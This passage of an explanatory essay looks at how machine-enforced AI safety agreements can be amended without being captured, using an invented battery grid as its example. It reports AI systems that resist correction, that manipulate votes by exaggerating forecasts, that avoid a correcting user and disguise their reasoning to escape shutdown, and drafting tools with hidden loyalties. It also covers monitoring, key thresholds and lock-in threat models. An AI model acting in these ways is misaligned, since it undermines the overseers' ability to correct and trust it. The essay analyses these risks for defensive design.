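If the new shield doesn't cover the robot's current state, the old shield stays in use until the new one does. Corsi and colleagues prove that this is safe if the obstacles don't move. The proof works because each shield treats everything the robot can't yet see as an obstacle, so a later discovery can't make the old shield's actions unsafe.

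The grid's old shield isn't cautious in that way, because it treats 44 °C as safe, which the delegates have just rejected. It also doesn't require the battery to cool, so the new shield might never take over. The engineers would need an additional transition shield under which hot batteries can only get cooler.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) extends shields beyond prohibitions to duties, such as repeatedly recharging each hospital's battery. The shield blocks forbidden actions and gradually makes neglected ones more likely. While the system is running, an operator can adjust how strongly the shield intervenes, for example when a hospital's battery is nearly empty.

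This shield can add specifications at runtime, but only if the system is in a state from which it can still meet the old and new ones together. A battery at 44 °C already violates a 40 °C limit, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Engineers have to check the system's state before they switch, whichever method they use.

### Monitoring through the change

The software that checks compliance has to change too. If engineers restart it, it loses its record of what has already happened. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a medical monitor that requests readings from a patient's sensors. The thermometer and then the pulse sensor must respond within two seconds. If doctors add a glucose sensor partway through a round, a restarted checker waits for the next round and leaves the current one unchecked.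 The paper's checker keeps its record of which sensors have responded and adds the glucose sensor to the list. It puts the change in the same queue as the sensor readings, so it still applies the old rule to earlier readings.

On a small microcontroller, this took 1.01 milliseconds per change, compared with 5.11 for replacing the checker. The main benefit on the grid is that checking continues without a break, since the time saved hardly matters there. Carwehl and colleagues tested their checker against traces with known answers, and it got all 180 right. They couldn't test rule changes during a run in the same way because they had no known answers for them.

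They also point out that changing a deadline can cause an immediate violation. Suppose hot batteries have ten minutes to cool, and the delegates shorten this to six. A battery that has already been cooling for seven minutes is then in breach, even though the controller was within the original limit.

In *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, Lanotte (2026) avoids this by judging every duty by the version of the specification in force when the duty arose, so later revisions can't turn a success into a failure or the reverse. This is a fair rule for penalties, since the operator shouldn't be punished for missing a deadline that didn't exist at the time. But the rule shouldn't stop the controller from cooling the battery faster if it can.

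### Testing a revision before it takes effect

Lanotte mainly addresses how to decide whether a revision proposed by an untrusted AI system should take effect at all. The method covers rules of the form "whenever A happens, B must follow within a certain time, in at least a given share of cases". On the grid, one such rule might be that whenever a cell goes above 39 °C, it must be back below 38 °C within ten minutes, at least 90% of the time. Suppose an AI tool detects that the controller is missing this deadline in hot weather and proposes 20 minutes instead.

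A program called the governor first checks the proposal against a protected core, which the designers set in advance and no revision can change. The core lists cases the rule must always cover, such as cells next to homes, and results the rule must always require. The designers also set limits on how far the deadline and the required share may vary. A proposal that leaves out the cells next to homes fails immediately.

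After a proposal passes, the old rule stays in force while the governor checks how often the system would have met the new one. The governor counts only cases that arise after it has selected the proposal, because the AI tool may have fitted the proposal to earlier ones. If the results are good enough, the new rule applies from the next event onwards.

An overall success rate can hide a complete failure in the protected cases. If 1% of cells are next to homes and the controller never cools those in time, but always cools the rest, the overall rate is

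$$0.01 \times 0 + 0.99 \times 1 = 99\%$$

which is well above the required 90%. The proposal also leaves the protected core untouched, since the rule still covers those cells on paper. Lanotte therefore requires the protected cases to pass a separate test.

### How many cases the test needs

After $q$ cases, of which a share $\hat p$ succeeded, the governor calculates a cautious lower estimate of the success rate:

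$$\hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(\pi^2q^2/6\delta\right)}{2q}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the estimate is ever too high. The $q^2$ allows the governor to check the result after every case. Without such a correction, repeated checking makes it more likely that a proposal is wrongly accepted. In one of Lanotte's simulations, the true success rate was 89.9%, just below the required 90%. An ordinary test, repeated after each case, wrongly accepted the proposal in 190 of 1,000 runs, while Lanotte's test accepted it in none.

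Suppose the parties accept a 2.5% risk of error for a revision and split it evenly between the overall test and the protected one, so $\delta$ is 0.0125. If every protected case succeeds, the estimate reaches 90% when the square root falls to 0.1, which takes 928 cases. If only 1% of all cases are protected, the governor has to watch about 928 / 0.01 = 92,800 cases to collect them. At 1,000 cases a day, the trial would last about 93 days, slightly longer than the 90-day delay that the grid's procedure imposes on reversible loosenings.

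The formula is very conservative, partly because it doesn't require cases to be independent. If they were independent, an exact test with the same allowance for repeated checking would need 141 flawless protected cases, or about 14,100 cases in all. Raising the required success rate to 99.9% increases the number of flawless protected cases needed to about 19 million under Lanotte's formula and about 25,000 under the exact test. Trials like this can therefore support a rule about routine cooling, but they can't replace a proof that long outages are rare.

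A good proposal can also fail to pass in any reasonable time. When the true success rate in protected cases was 92%, none of 100 simulated trials of 150,000 events each ended in acceptance. The method allows only one proposal per version of the specification, so a proposal that never passes blocks all later ones. Letting the governor try again would require dividing the accepted risk of error among the attempts.

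The separate test caught failures that the overall success rate hid. Lanotte tested a proposal to give hospital staff more time to respond to alarms, using 30,000 simulated alarms. The success rate was 95.3% overall but only 60.8% for critical alarms. A test of the overall rate accepted the proposal after 3,321 alarms, while the combined test never accepted it. In another experiment, an AI model repeatedly revised a rule as conditions changed. The governor approved at least one revision while protected cases were below their threshold in 27 of 100 histories when it used only the overall rate, and in none when it used both tests. Both experiments used simulated data, and the probabilities in the hospital example don't come from real patients.

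The parties can also limit the total risk over many revisions. If they allow a 2.5% risk for the first revision and halve it for each later one, the probability of ever approving a revision based on an overestimate stays below 5%. This requires little extra evidence, since the second revision would need 966 flawless protected cases instead of 928.

### What the test can't promise

Passing the test is evidence about the cases the governor watched, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will do well afterwards. Lanotte points out that two possible futures can fit the same test results equally well and then differ completely. To apply the results to later cases, the parties have to assume that conditions will stay the same.

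That assumption is especially doubtful when the change affects how the controller behaves. During the trial, the old rule still requires the controller to cool cells within ten minutes. Once it has 20, it may start cooling later and use up the extra time. The same problem would make a trial of a higher temperature limit almost useless, because batteries that never go above 45 °C provide no evidence about 47 °C. The engineers would have to run a few batteries at 47 °C somewhere safe.

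A computer model could provide some of the missing evidence, but small errors matter more in rare cases. If a model's probabilities are off by 0.1 percentage points and only 1% of cases are protected, its success rate for those cases could be off by about 10 percentage points.

### From the test to the fallback

The grid's engineers can go through the same steps for a tighter limit and a looser one, but the details differ.

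| Step | Lowering the limit to 40 °C | Raising the limit to 47 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Compare the new controller's decisions with the old one's for as long as the hazard allows | Run a few batteries at 47 °C, with separate results for those most at risk |
| Check the state | Record temperatures, interruptions used and unfinished duties | The same |
| Switch | Cool hot batteries under the transition requirement, then start the new limit | Start the new limit a few batteries at a time |
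| Watch | Judge old duties by the old terms and new ones by the new terms | The same, with extra checks for heat damage |
| Return to a fallback | Use a simpler controller certified for 40 °C that can also cool hot batteries | Use the old controller, once the batteries are cool enough |

A 93-day statistical test is too slow for an urgent tightening. The safety officer's temporary limit can protect the batteries while the engineers finish a shorter test.

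The parties should also decide in advance what triggers the fallback. Zudaire and colleagues' drone switches to a preset controller if the current one has no response to an event. On the grid, a missed cooling deadline next to a home could be another trigger.

If the new specification is stricter, the old controller is a poor fallback because it would let the batteries heat up to 45 °C again. If the new specification is looser, the old controller is a natural fallback, but its certificate covers only batteries at or below 45 °C. A battery that has reached 46 °C needs two minutes to cool before the old controller can safely take over. The engineers therefore have to work out how to switch back, including the transition requirement, before they make the first switch.

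## Protecting the amendment channel from capture

A controller that reliably enforces its specification will enforce a forged one just as reliably. Suppose someone who would gain £1 million a year from running the invented grid's batteries at 50 °C forges an amendment that raises the limit from 45 °C. Human staff might question the change and reverse it within a week, after the forger had gained about £19,000. A controller would keep to the new limit until somebody changed it back. The verifier wouldn't catch the forgery, because it checks the controller against whatever specification it receives.

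Strong enforcement therefore makes the amendment channel more valuable. The channel consists of the people, keys, software and procedures through which a change reaches the running system.

| Step | What someone could do by capturing it |
|---|---|
| Proposing | Keep a new limit on fires off the agenda |
| Drafting | Hide a loosening in a definition |
| Voting | Buy enough votes to raise the temperature limit |
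| Translating | Turn "no cell above 43 °C" into a limit on the average |
| Signing | Approve a version that the delegates rejected |
| Installing | Load a version that nobody has seen |

Later steps usually involve fewer people. Changing the result of a vote takes several delegates, but one engineer with access to the controller might be able to install a specification alone. Capture of an earlier step is harder to notice because the change then goes through all the later steps properly.

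### Borrowed and bought votes

Beanstalk is a cryptocurrency project whose members vote on changes to the software that holds their funds. In April 2022, an attacker used a loan, repaid almost at once, to gain enough voting weight to pass a proposal. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement from the project's developers, Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft at about $77 million of users' assets. Fortune (2022) reports that the attacker emptied the account in 13 seconds. At the time, the software carried out successful proposals automatically, so no person had to approve the result.

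The developers shut off voting and paused the system. When it restarted, Beanstalk had moved the votes to a separate website and given nine people keys to the software. Beanstalk's *BCM Process* explains that five of them must sign each change, after checking that the code matches the public proposal. Votes last up to seven days and count only the holdings that a member had when voting opened and still has, so a loan that lasts a few seconds is no longer enough to win one.

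In September 2026, another attacker bought votes instead of borrowing them and took control of two applications on Neutron, a blockchain that had gone into long-term maintenance earlier that year. Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, reports that the votes cost $20,199 and the initial losses came to $9.5 million. Neutron's operators paused it, and the operators of Cosmos Hub, a connected network, halted theirs for over 24 hours. According to White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, the attacker got away with $1.8 million, and the operators moved some of the trapped funds to a wallet that needs several signatures. Neither Toon nor White reports a change to Neutron's voting rules.

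A company could control six of the grid's nine votes by buying the operator and the battery owners, even though the votes themselves can't be bought on an open market. A reversible loosening needs seven votes, so the company would still be one short. That wouldn't be much of a safeguard unless the delegates treated the two parties as one, because the company would need only one more delegate.

### Changes that skipped the approval process

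The AI company xAI had a problem at the installation step. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt, the written instructions given to its chatbot Grok before each conversation, for Grok's replies on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. It didn't name the person or explain how they had done it. The Decoder reports that xAI had blamed a former OpenAI employee for another unauthorised change that February.

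After the May incident, xAI began publishing its prompts. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The published prompts proved incomplete within two months. When Grok produced antisemitic messages in July, xAI blamed instructions that did not appear in them, as the software developer Simon Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended automating the updates. By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reported that xAI was regularly releasing the full text.

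A system prompt is much looser than a formal specification, and xAI can change it without anyone else's consent. But the grid's controller could have the same weakness if the delegates protected the vote and left installation to one company.

### How many keys

Suppose the controller accepts a new specification only if enough key holders sign it. An attacker gets control of any one key with probability 5%, independently of the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the probability that the attacker gets enough keys is

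$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.05^{j}\,0.95^{5-j}\approx 0.12\%$$

compared with 5% for a single key. Requiring more signatures makes an attack harder, but it also makes it harder to install a good amendment. If each holder is unavailable 5% of the time, also independently, the figures are as follows.

| Signatures needed | Attacker gets enough keys | Enough holders are available |
|---|---|---|
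| 1 of 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.88% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 97.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 77% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 99.997% |

A 5-of-5 rule would leave the parties unable to act 23% of the time, which is dangerous if the amendment is meant to prevent fires. Any one holder could also block a change the delegates had approved. Beanstalk's 5-of-9 rule is about as secure as 4-of-5 in this calculation and much less likely to fail when needed, though the parties have to find nine trustworthy people.

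The calculation fails if one event can compromise several keys. Suppose all the holders use the same signing software, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker can make it sign anything. The 3-of-5 rule then fails with probability

$$0.01 + 0.99\times 0.0012 \approx 1.1\%$$

which is almost ten times the earlier figure. With nine holders and the same software, the risk would still be at least 1%. Pressure has the same effect. An employer that can dismiss three of the five holders, or a government that can imprison them, in practice controls three keys.

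Beanstalk tries to prevent pressure on its signers by keeping them anonymous, even to one another. But a party called Publius selects the signers and knows who they are, and Beanstalk acknowledges that this makes Publius the main target for an attacker. Publius's lawyer also has a list of the signers and can release it if Publius is compromised. The grid's parties would do better to choose their holders separately, from different organisations that don't share a software supplier or, if possible, a government.

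### Time to notice

A delay between approval and installation gives people a chance to find a forged or misleading change. In August 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance spotted a suspicious proposal that seemed to target another organisation's treasury of about $1.2 million. Faridi (2026) reports in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* that fewer than 48 hours remained before the proposal could take effect.

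If reviewers have a 10% chance of noticing a bad change on any given day, they have a 19% chance of catching it within two days, 52% within a week and 96% within 30 days. Waiting longer adds little protection, and the grid's 90-day delay on a good amendment worth £1 million a year costs about £250,000. Even 90 days may achieve nothing if nobody reads the proposals or everyone reads the same misleading summary.

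Someone other than the key holders must also be able to cancel the change during the delay, because an attacker who has captured the key holders can ignore every warning. A regulator could hold a separate key that suspends an installation until the delegates vote again. The regulator could misuse that key to obstruct amendments, so each suspension should expire after a few weeks.

Attackers will also look for an emergency route that avoids the delay. Beanstalk's signers can change the software without a vote to fix a bug or security flaw, as long as they notify the public. The grid's safety officer can only tighten limits, so someone who stole the officer's key could waste battery capacity but couldn't let the batteries run hotter.

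### Knowing what is installed

Publishing the differences between versions lets outsiders look for changes that the official summary leaves out. Willison did this in April 2026 with Anthropic's published prompts, splitting them into separate files so that each edit was visible. But the mismatch at xAI shows that a public copy is useful only if it matches the version in use. The grid's controller could publish a fingerprint of the specification it is enforcing, and each party could compare it with the fingerprint of the approved file. The parties would need to read the controller's fingerprint through hardware that the installer doesn't control; otherwise, a forged controller could report the old fingerprint. Publication may also reveal weak points to attackers, so some details might have to go only to the parties' engineers.

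Beanstalk's signers compile the proposed code themselves and check that its fingerprint matches the version awaiting installation, but this doesn't test whether the code correctly translates the written proposal. The grid could have two teams translate each amendment separately, then use a verifier to check whether the two results permit the same behaviours.

If each team independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, both will be wrong only 1% of the time, and even then comparing their translations will miss the error only if the translations are equivalent. This doubles the translation work and requires an investigation at least 18% of the time, when exactly one team is wrong. The teams should use different AI tools, and they should ask the delegates about ambiguous wording instead of guessing, because they might both guess wrong in the same way.

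### When the controller gains from an amendment

The controller may also have an incentive to influence amendments. Suppose it earns points for supplying power and loses points for breaking the specification. It can earn 100 points next year under the 45 °C limit, but could earn 110 under a 47 °C limit. If engineers score it by whichever specification is in force, it gains 10 points by getting the limit raised, perhaps by exaggerating its forecasts of a power shortage.

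Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this incentive in systems that learn to maximise a reward. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, and $\Theta_t$ the objective in force then. An ordinary system planning at time $k$ maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

and can raise it by changing $\Theta_t$. The proposed remedy is to judge the whole plan by the current objective:

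$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Running at 46 °C next year then counts as a breach even if the delegates have since allowed it, so the controller gains nothing from persuading them to allow it.

The obvious objection is that the controller may now gain from keeping the specification as it is. If it expects its later decisions to follow the amended terms, any amendment looks bad by the current ones. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider a variant that plans as if the current objective would guide all its later decisions too. On the grid, the scores might be:

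| How the controller scores its plans | Limit falls to 40 °C | Limit stays at 45 °C | Limit rises to 47 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the specification in force at the time | 80 | 100 | 110 |
| By the current specification, expecting the change | 80 | 100 | 60 |
| By the current specification, ignoring the change | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Only a controller that ignores the change has nothing to gain from influencing the vote. Everitt and colleagues show the same pattern in a simulated agent that should collect diamonds but starts with a reward for collecting rocks. A user will correct the mistake if the agent walks past them. An ordinary agent does best by altering its reward so that both rocks and diamonds count. An agent that judges outcomes by its current reward and expects that reward to change avoids the user and collects rocks. If it ignores possible changes instead, it lets the user correct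 it and collects diamonds.

A controller that ignores future changes to its specification won't prepare for them. If the delegates have voted for 40 °C from next month, it won't start cooling the batteries early unless engineers add a transition requirement. It also has no incentive to protect its specification from an outside attacker.

The result also assumes that the objective affects the world only through the system's own actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world, not on what the objective later becomes. The first assumption could easily fail on the grid. If owners connect more batteries when the published limit is stricter, the controller can gain from a stricter limit, whatever it assumes about its later decisions. Everitt and colleagues also leave aside the possibility that training produces a system with a different aim from the one its designers rewarded.

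One alternative is a system that learns what its users want and treats their updates as evidence. Such a system can prepare for several possible amendments, but it may disregard an actual amendment that it judges uninformative. That would be unacceptable on the grid, where the delegates' vote has to be binding.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes another way to remove the incentive to resist updates. The system can refuse updates without losing reward, so it gains nothing by preventing them in ways that reduce its reward. Its reward for an action is the value it predicts for that action if it refuses updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. Suppose normal operation is worth 100 points and delaying a vote on an amendment reduces this to 99. With a bonus of 0.1, the system does best by operating normally and accepting the amendment, which earns 100.1.

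The method produced the intended behaviour in small simulated worlds. When Hudson applied it to language models through their prompts, the models were much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down. Hudson notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage a system from preventing updates when doing so has no downside for the system. The method also covers only updates through designated channels, and a system that reliably accepts those updates will still accept them if the channel is captured. Making the controller easier to amend therefore makes the keys and delays more important.

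None of this fully separates the controller from the vote, because its ordinary work affects what people want. After years without an outage, residents may accept hotter batteries or demand even fewer interruptions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define a good objective when an AI system can influence people's preferences. Each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. The delegates should at least get their forecasts and temperature readings from equipment that the controller can't alter.

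### Drafts with a hidden loyalty

An AI tool that drafts amendments could secretly favour one party, either because its developer trained it to or because someone tampered with it. Its output could still pass every formal check, as can the output of proof-repair tools that alter the theorem. It could also favour one party considerably without writing anything false, for example by settling each ambiguous definition the way the operator prefers.

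The parties could check whether the drafting tool's ambiguous choices favour the operator too often. Suppose a fair tool would favour the operator in half of these choices and a biased one in 70%. If reviewers raise an alarm when at least 15 of 20 choices favour the operator, they will catch the biased tool only 42% of the time and wrongly flag a fair one 2% of the time. With 100 choices and a threshold of 61, they will catch the biased tool 98% of the time, with about the same rate of false alarms. But people must judge which party each choice favours, and the test won't catch a tool that drafts fairly until one particularly valuable amendment comes up.

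It is safer to limit what the drafting tool can do. It should have no key, no access to the controller and no part in deciding which voting threshold applies to its own proposal. Each party can also ask a different AI system to criticise the draft, and the verifier can list behaviours that the new text permits and the old text didn't. That list would show where the amendment loosens the specification, even if the tool had behaved perfectly in every earlier draft, provided the world model can represent the difference.

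## Checking that the agreement can still be changed

Every safeguard against a forged amendment also slows down a genuine one. As the parties to the invented grid agreement add keys, delays and reviews, they may become unable to change the 45 °C limit in practice, even though the agreement still has a procedure for changing it.

Human institutions can usually change without formal amendment. Courts reinterpret old rules, officials stop enforcing them and people disobey them. English juries in the 18th century often valued stolen goods at just under the amount that carried the death penalty, long before Parliament repealed that penalty. In discussing the US Constitution, *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* notes that many legal scholars argue new constitutional rules can emerge and become entrenched without formal amendment.

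Exact enforcement by a machine removes most of this flexibility. If the temperature limit turns out to be absurd on a freezing night, no engineer can let a battery run at 45.2 °C to keep a hospital warm. The parties partly wanted this, since the same discretion would let the operator cheat. But any change has to go through the formal procedure, and if that procedure stops working, the original agreement stays in force.

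### The case that AI could make institutions permanent

In 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in detail that AI could make an institution last almost indefinitely. The research group Forethought published their work as *AGI and Lock-in* in 2023. Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The argument has four premises.

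First, an institution could store its goals without loss. If it keeps five copies of a record, and each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted at a given place in the record, most copies will be wrong at that place only about once in 100,000 times. A written rule may still be unclear in a new situation, so the institution could also store an AI system that had learned what the founders meant and could answer questions about it.

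Second, people could build AI systems that pursue those goals. Nobody can yet do this reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues think solving a fairly easy version of the problem would be enough, because the systems need only human-level ability and an institution without rivals could use slow, expensive methods to check them.

Third, the institution could stop its goals from drifting as the AI systems learned. It could reload an original copy to judge hard cases, or have several copies vote. It could also keep the systems from encountering any argument that reliably changed their values. In the extreme case, it could halt progress in philosophy and technology.

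Fourth, nobody could overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with uncontested military and economic power, staffed by loyal AI systems, could prevent the invasions, succession crises, new technologies and rebellions that have brought down past states.

They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They consider the premises about storage and overthrow solid and the other two less certain. They argue mainly that such an institution is feasible, not that it is likely.

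William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) applies the argument to treaties. Two countries could bind themselves indefinitely if each could verify that all military and police AI in both countries would obey the treaty. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add that a single country could commit itself irrevocably, for example to retaliate against an attack even if retaliating would harm it greatly.

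MacAskill also argues that lock-in doesn't require permanent control from the start. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Lock-in also doesn't require anyone to lose the power to change things, because the people in charge may never want to change them.

### Shocks, competitors and mistakes

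One reply is that some outside event will always upset the arrangement, as wars have upset most earlier ones. Finnveden and colleagues accept this for an encounter with a more powerful alien civilisation, but think a dominant institution could handle disasters on Earth by keeping copies of everything it needs in many places. The reply is much stronger for the grid agreement, because its parties don't control an army and a government could cut the cables.

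Competition could also end a bad agreement. If the agreement made power too expensive, factories would move to regions with better terms. A dominant world institution would face no such competition. MacAskill points out that military competition could also fade without such an institution, if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. The grid's operator could still lose customers in that case, but residents who can't afford to move would still be stuck with the agreement.

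A third reply is that any specification will contain mistakes that eventually cause it to fail. Whether that happens depends on who suffers from the mistake. If it ruined the owners' batteries within a year, the parties would renegotiate quickly, but a mistake that slowly harmed people without votes could last for decades.

In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He called his treatment of it hand-wavy and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail, but they acknowledge that hardly anyone may want an institution they couldn't later change.

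These replies give reason to doubt that most agreements would stay unchanged forever. They give much less reason to expect a change within the next 20 years, which is a long time to live with a dangerous battery limit.

### Unanimity in a growing group

An agreement can also become practically impossible to amend without anyone planning it. Suppose each party accepts a good amendment with probability 0.95, independently of the others. If all $n$ parties must approve, the amendment passes with probability $0.95^n$. The table compares this with a rule that requires approval from nine tenths of the parties.

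| Parties | Unanimity | Nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 91% |
| 50 | 8% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99% |

Under unanimity, 100 parties would need about 170 attempts on average to pass one good amendment. To do as well as ten parties, each would have to accept good amendments about 99.5% of the time. Under the nine-tenths rule, adding parties makes good amendments easier to pass, because a few mistaken refusals no longer block them.

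Parties that have the same evidence will agree more often than the table implies. But if a party has a lasting reason to refuse, trying again won't help.

The parties should therefore replace unanimity while the group is still small. If they judge a change to the voting rule as they judge other amendments, ten parties have a 60% chance of adopting the nine-tenths rule, while 100 parties have almost none. Under the grid's amendment rule, all nine delegates must vote for a change, so a good change has a 63% chance of passing. If four more parties joined with three delegates each, the chance would fall to 34%.

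### How long constitutions last

Most national constitutions don't last. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton put the mean lifespan since 1789 at 17 years. In their book *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, they report that only half survive for more than 19 years. Elkins and colleagues (2007) see ambitious leaders as a principal threat to constitutions, and find that wars and other crises destabilise them.

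Constitutions tend to last longer if many groups took part in adopting them, the text is specific, and amending it is fairly easy. Norway's 1814 constitution is a good example. Ginsburg and Melton count 316 amendments to it, made in 67 different years, according to The Local. The US Constitution has lasted even longer, although they rate it poorly on all three features.

Making an agreement easier to amend may help only up to a point. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, quotes Elkins and colleagues' finding that extremely flexible constitutions face a higher risk of replacement. He doubts it, partly because they measured flexibility by how often countries amended their constitutions, and partly because they included authoritarian states, where the text may not constrain anyone.

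Researchers also disagree about whether the formal amendment rule matters. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton studied 790 constitutions and found no statistically significant effect of the formal rules. They argue that a country's "amendment culture", which they measured by how often the country had amended its previous constitution, predicts change better.

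Tsebelis objects that past amendments are a poor measure of culture and can hide the effect of the rules. He built an index of how hard it is to amend the constitutions of 94 democracies and asked experts to rate the importance of each country's amendments. Important amendments were rare in countries with strict rules, but their frequency varied much more among countries with easy rules, because an easy procedure permits change without causing it. Tarabar and Young (2020), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, also found that the amendment rate under a country's previous constitution wasn't a robust predictor of its later rate once they controlled for cultural traits such as individualism. But more individualistic countries did amend more often, so culture may still matter.

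Tsebelis's result is the better guide for a machine-enforced agreement, because software won't relax a strict rule as a court might. Still, a rule that makes amendment easy isn't enough if the parties never use it.

People who can't amend a constitution can replace it, so rigid constitutions often don't last long. But if a controller keeps enforcing an AI safety agreement's old terms until the right people sign new ones, replacing the agreement may be as hard as amending it. A rigid agreement could then last a long time even though nobody wants it, so its age wouldn't show that it was working well.

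### When everyone consults the same AI

A good amendment procedure can also go unused because the parties have all come to think alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how this could happen when people take advice from a language model that learns from them.

In their mathematical model, people gather their own evidence about an unknown quantity and also consult an AI adviser. The adviser bases its view partly on theirs, but each person treats it as independent evidence and so counts their own opinion twice. Let $n$ be the number of people, $\lambda_1$ the weight that the adviser gives to each person's view, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the adviser's. A weight of 1 means treating another's view as being as reliable as one's own. If

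$$n\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

the feedback amplifies itself, and the group becomes confident in a false answer. Below that threshold, it eventually finds the truth. In simulations with the product at 0.9, the group's estimates approached the right value, while at 1.1 every run settled on a wrong one.

If all nine of the grid's delegates relied on one such adviser and the two weights were equal, any value above 1/3 would be enough. With 100 users, the threshold would be 0.1, although people may give less weight to each opinion in a larger group.

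Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each simulated person started with an opinion from a Reddit debate and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising everyone's opinions. On all four topics tested, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence that might have changed their minds.

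The third test used records of about 838,000 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over a year. The researchers measured the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. If feedback reduces this diversity, its trend should turn downwards when a model trained on newer human data replaces an old one. On their main measure, this happened at all three updates they could test.

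Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, diversity on this measure fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures showed a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and neither was in the main measure. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. A narrower range of ideas in chatbot messages also doesn't show that anyone's beliefs have become hard to change.

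This is weak evidence of lock-in, but the precautions are easy to take. The delegates could write down their views before consulting an AI adviser. They could also use an adviser that bases its advice on engineering data instead of the delegates' past opinions, which would bring $\lambda_1$ close to zero.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues more broadly that institutions and values reinforce each other, so AI aligned with people's present preferences helps keep bad institutions in place. On the grid, a controller trained to satisfy residents used to frequent power cuts might never lead them to expect better.

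### Should any terms be permanent?

The parties may want to make some terms impossible to change by any vote, for instance to protect minorities. The legal scholar Richard Albert argues in *America's Amoral Constitution* that no right in the US Constitution is absolute and no rule unamendable, which he sees as a threat to liberal democratic principles. A large enough coalition could lawfully remove any protection. On the grid, giving battery owners a permanent right to disconnect their own batteries would protect them even if the number of other parties grew.

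Permanent terms might also prevent a seizure of power. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill discusses the danger that leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to institutions. A permanent ban on amendments that give one party sole control would make it harder for that party to hold power for ten years and use that time to secure the next 20. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some stability may be needed to keep bad values from being locked in.

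The third reason is to make promises credible. Rivals who don't trust each other might accept a compromise if an AI system would enforce it even if they later changed their minds. But most promises need to last only as long as the investment or risk behind them. A temporary agreement can also be easier to join. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began in the 1960s under interim agreements. Negotiations on definitive agreements started five years later, and the new agreements took effect four years after that. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped bring in countries other than the United States.

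The main objection to making a clause permanent is that it might lock in a moral error. Until 1808, the US Constitution prohibited any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. In 1861, Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred federal interference with slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. Supporters of both measures could claim to be protecting a minority of states and making a promise credible.

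*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that people can never list everything they value, so a fixed objective will leave out things that later turn out to matter. Its example is an AI system designed in 2026 that neglects the welfare of digital minds and by 2050 is too entrenched to change. A term with a 1% chance each year of becoming seriously wrong has about a 40% chance of doing so within 50 years.

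Later residents would bear most of that risk without having agreed to it. The case for permanence is therefore strongest for terms that protect their ability to choose, such as a ban on destroying the amendment keys, and weak for terms that choose for them, such as a fixed temperature.

Even a procedural rule can be wrong, for instance if it denies a vote to people who should have one. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting. The grid's protected core, which ordinary amendments can't change, could have a very slow approved route for changing it. A change might need two votes of eight delegates, held ten years apart, with the old rule in force until the second vote. A coalition that wanted to abolish the owners' right to disconnect would have to hold together for a decade, but residents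 could still correct a moral mistake within their lifetimes.

### Four checks

The parties can look for signs of freezing once a year. They should start by listing who can change each clause, including the key holders and engineers who have to act after a vote. The list for the grid might look like this:

| Clause | Votes needed | Last changed | Time taken by latest trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 °C limit | 7 of 9 | 3 years ago | 110 days |
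| Definition of a long outage | 7 of 9 | Never | 160 days |
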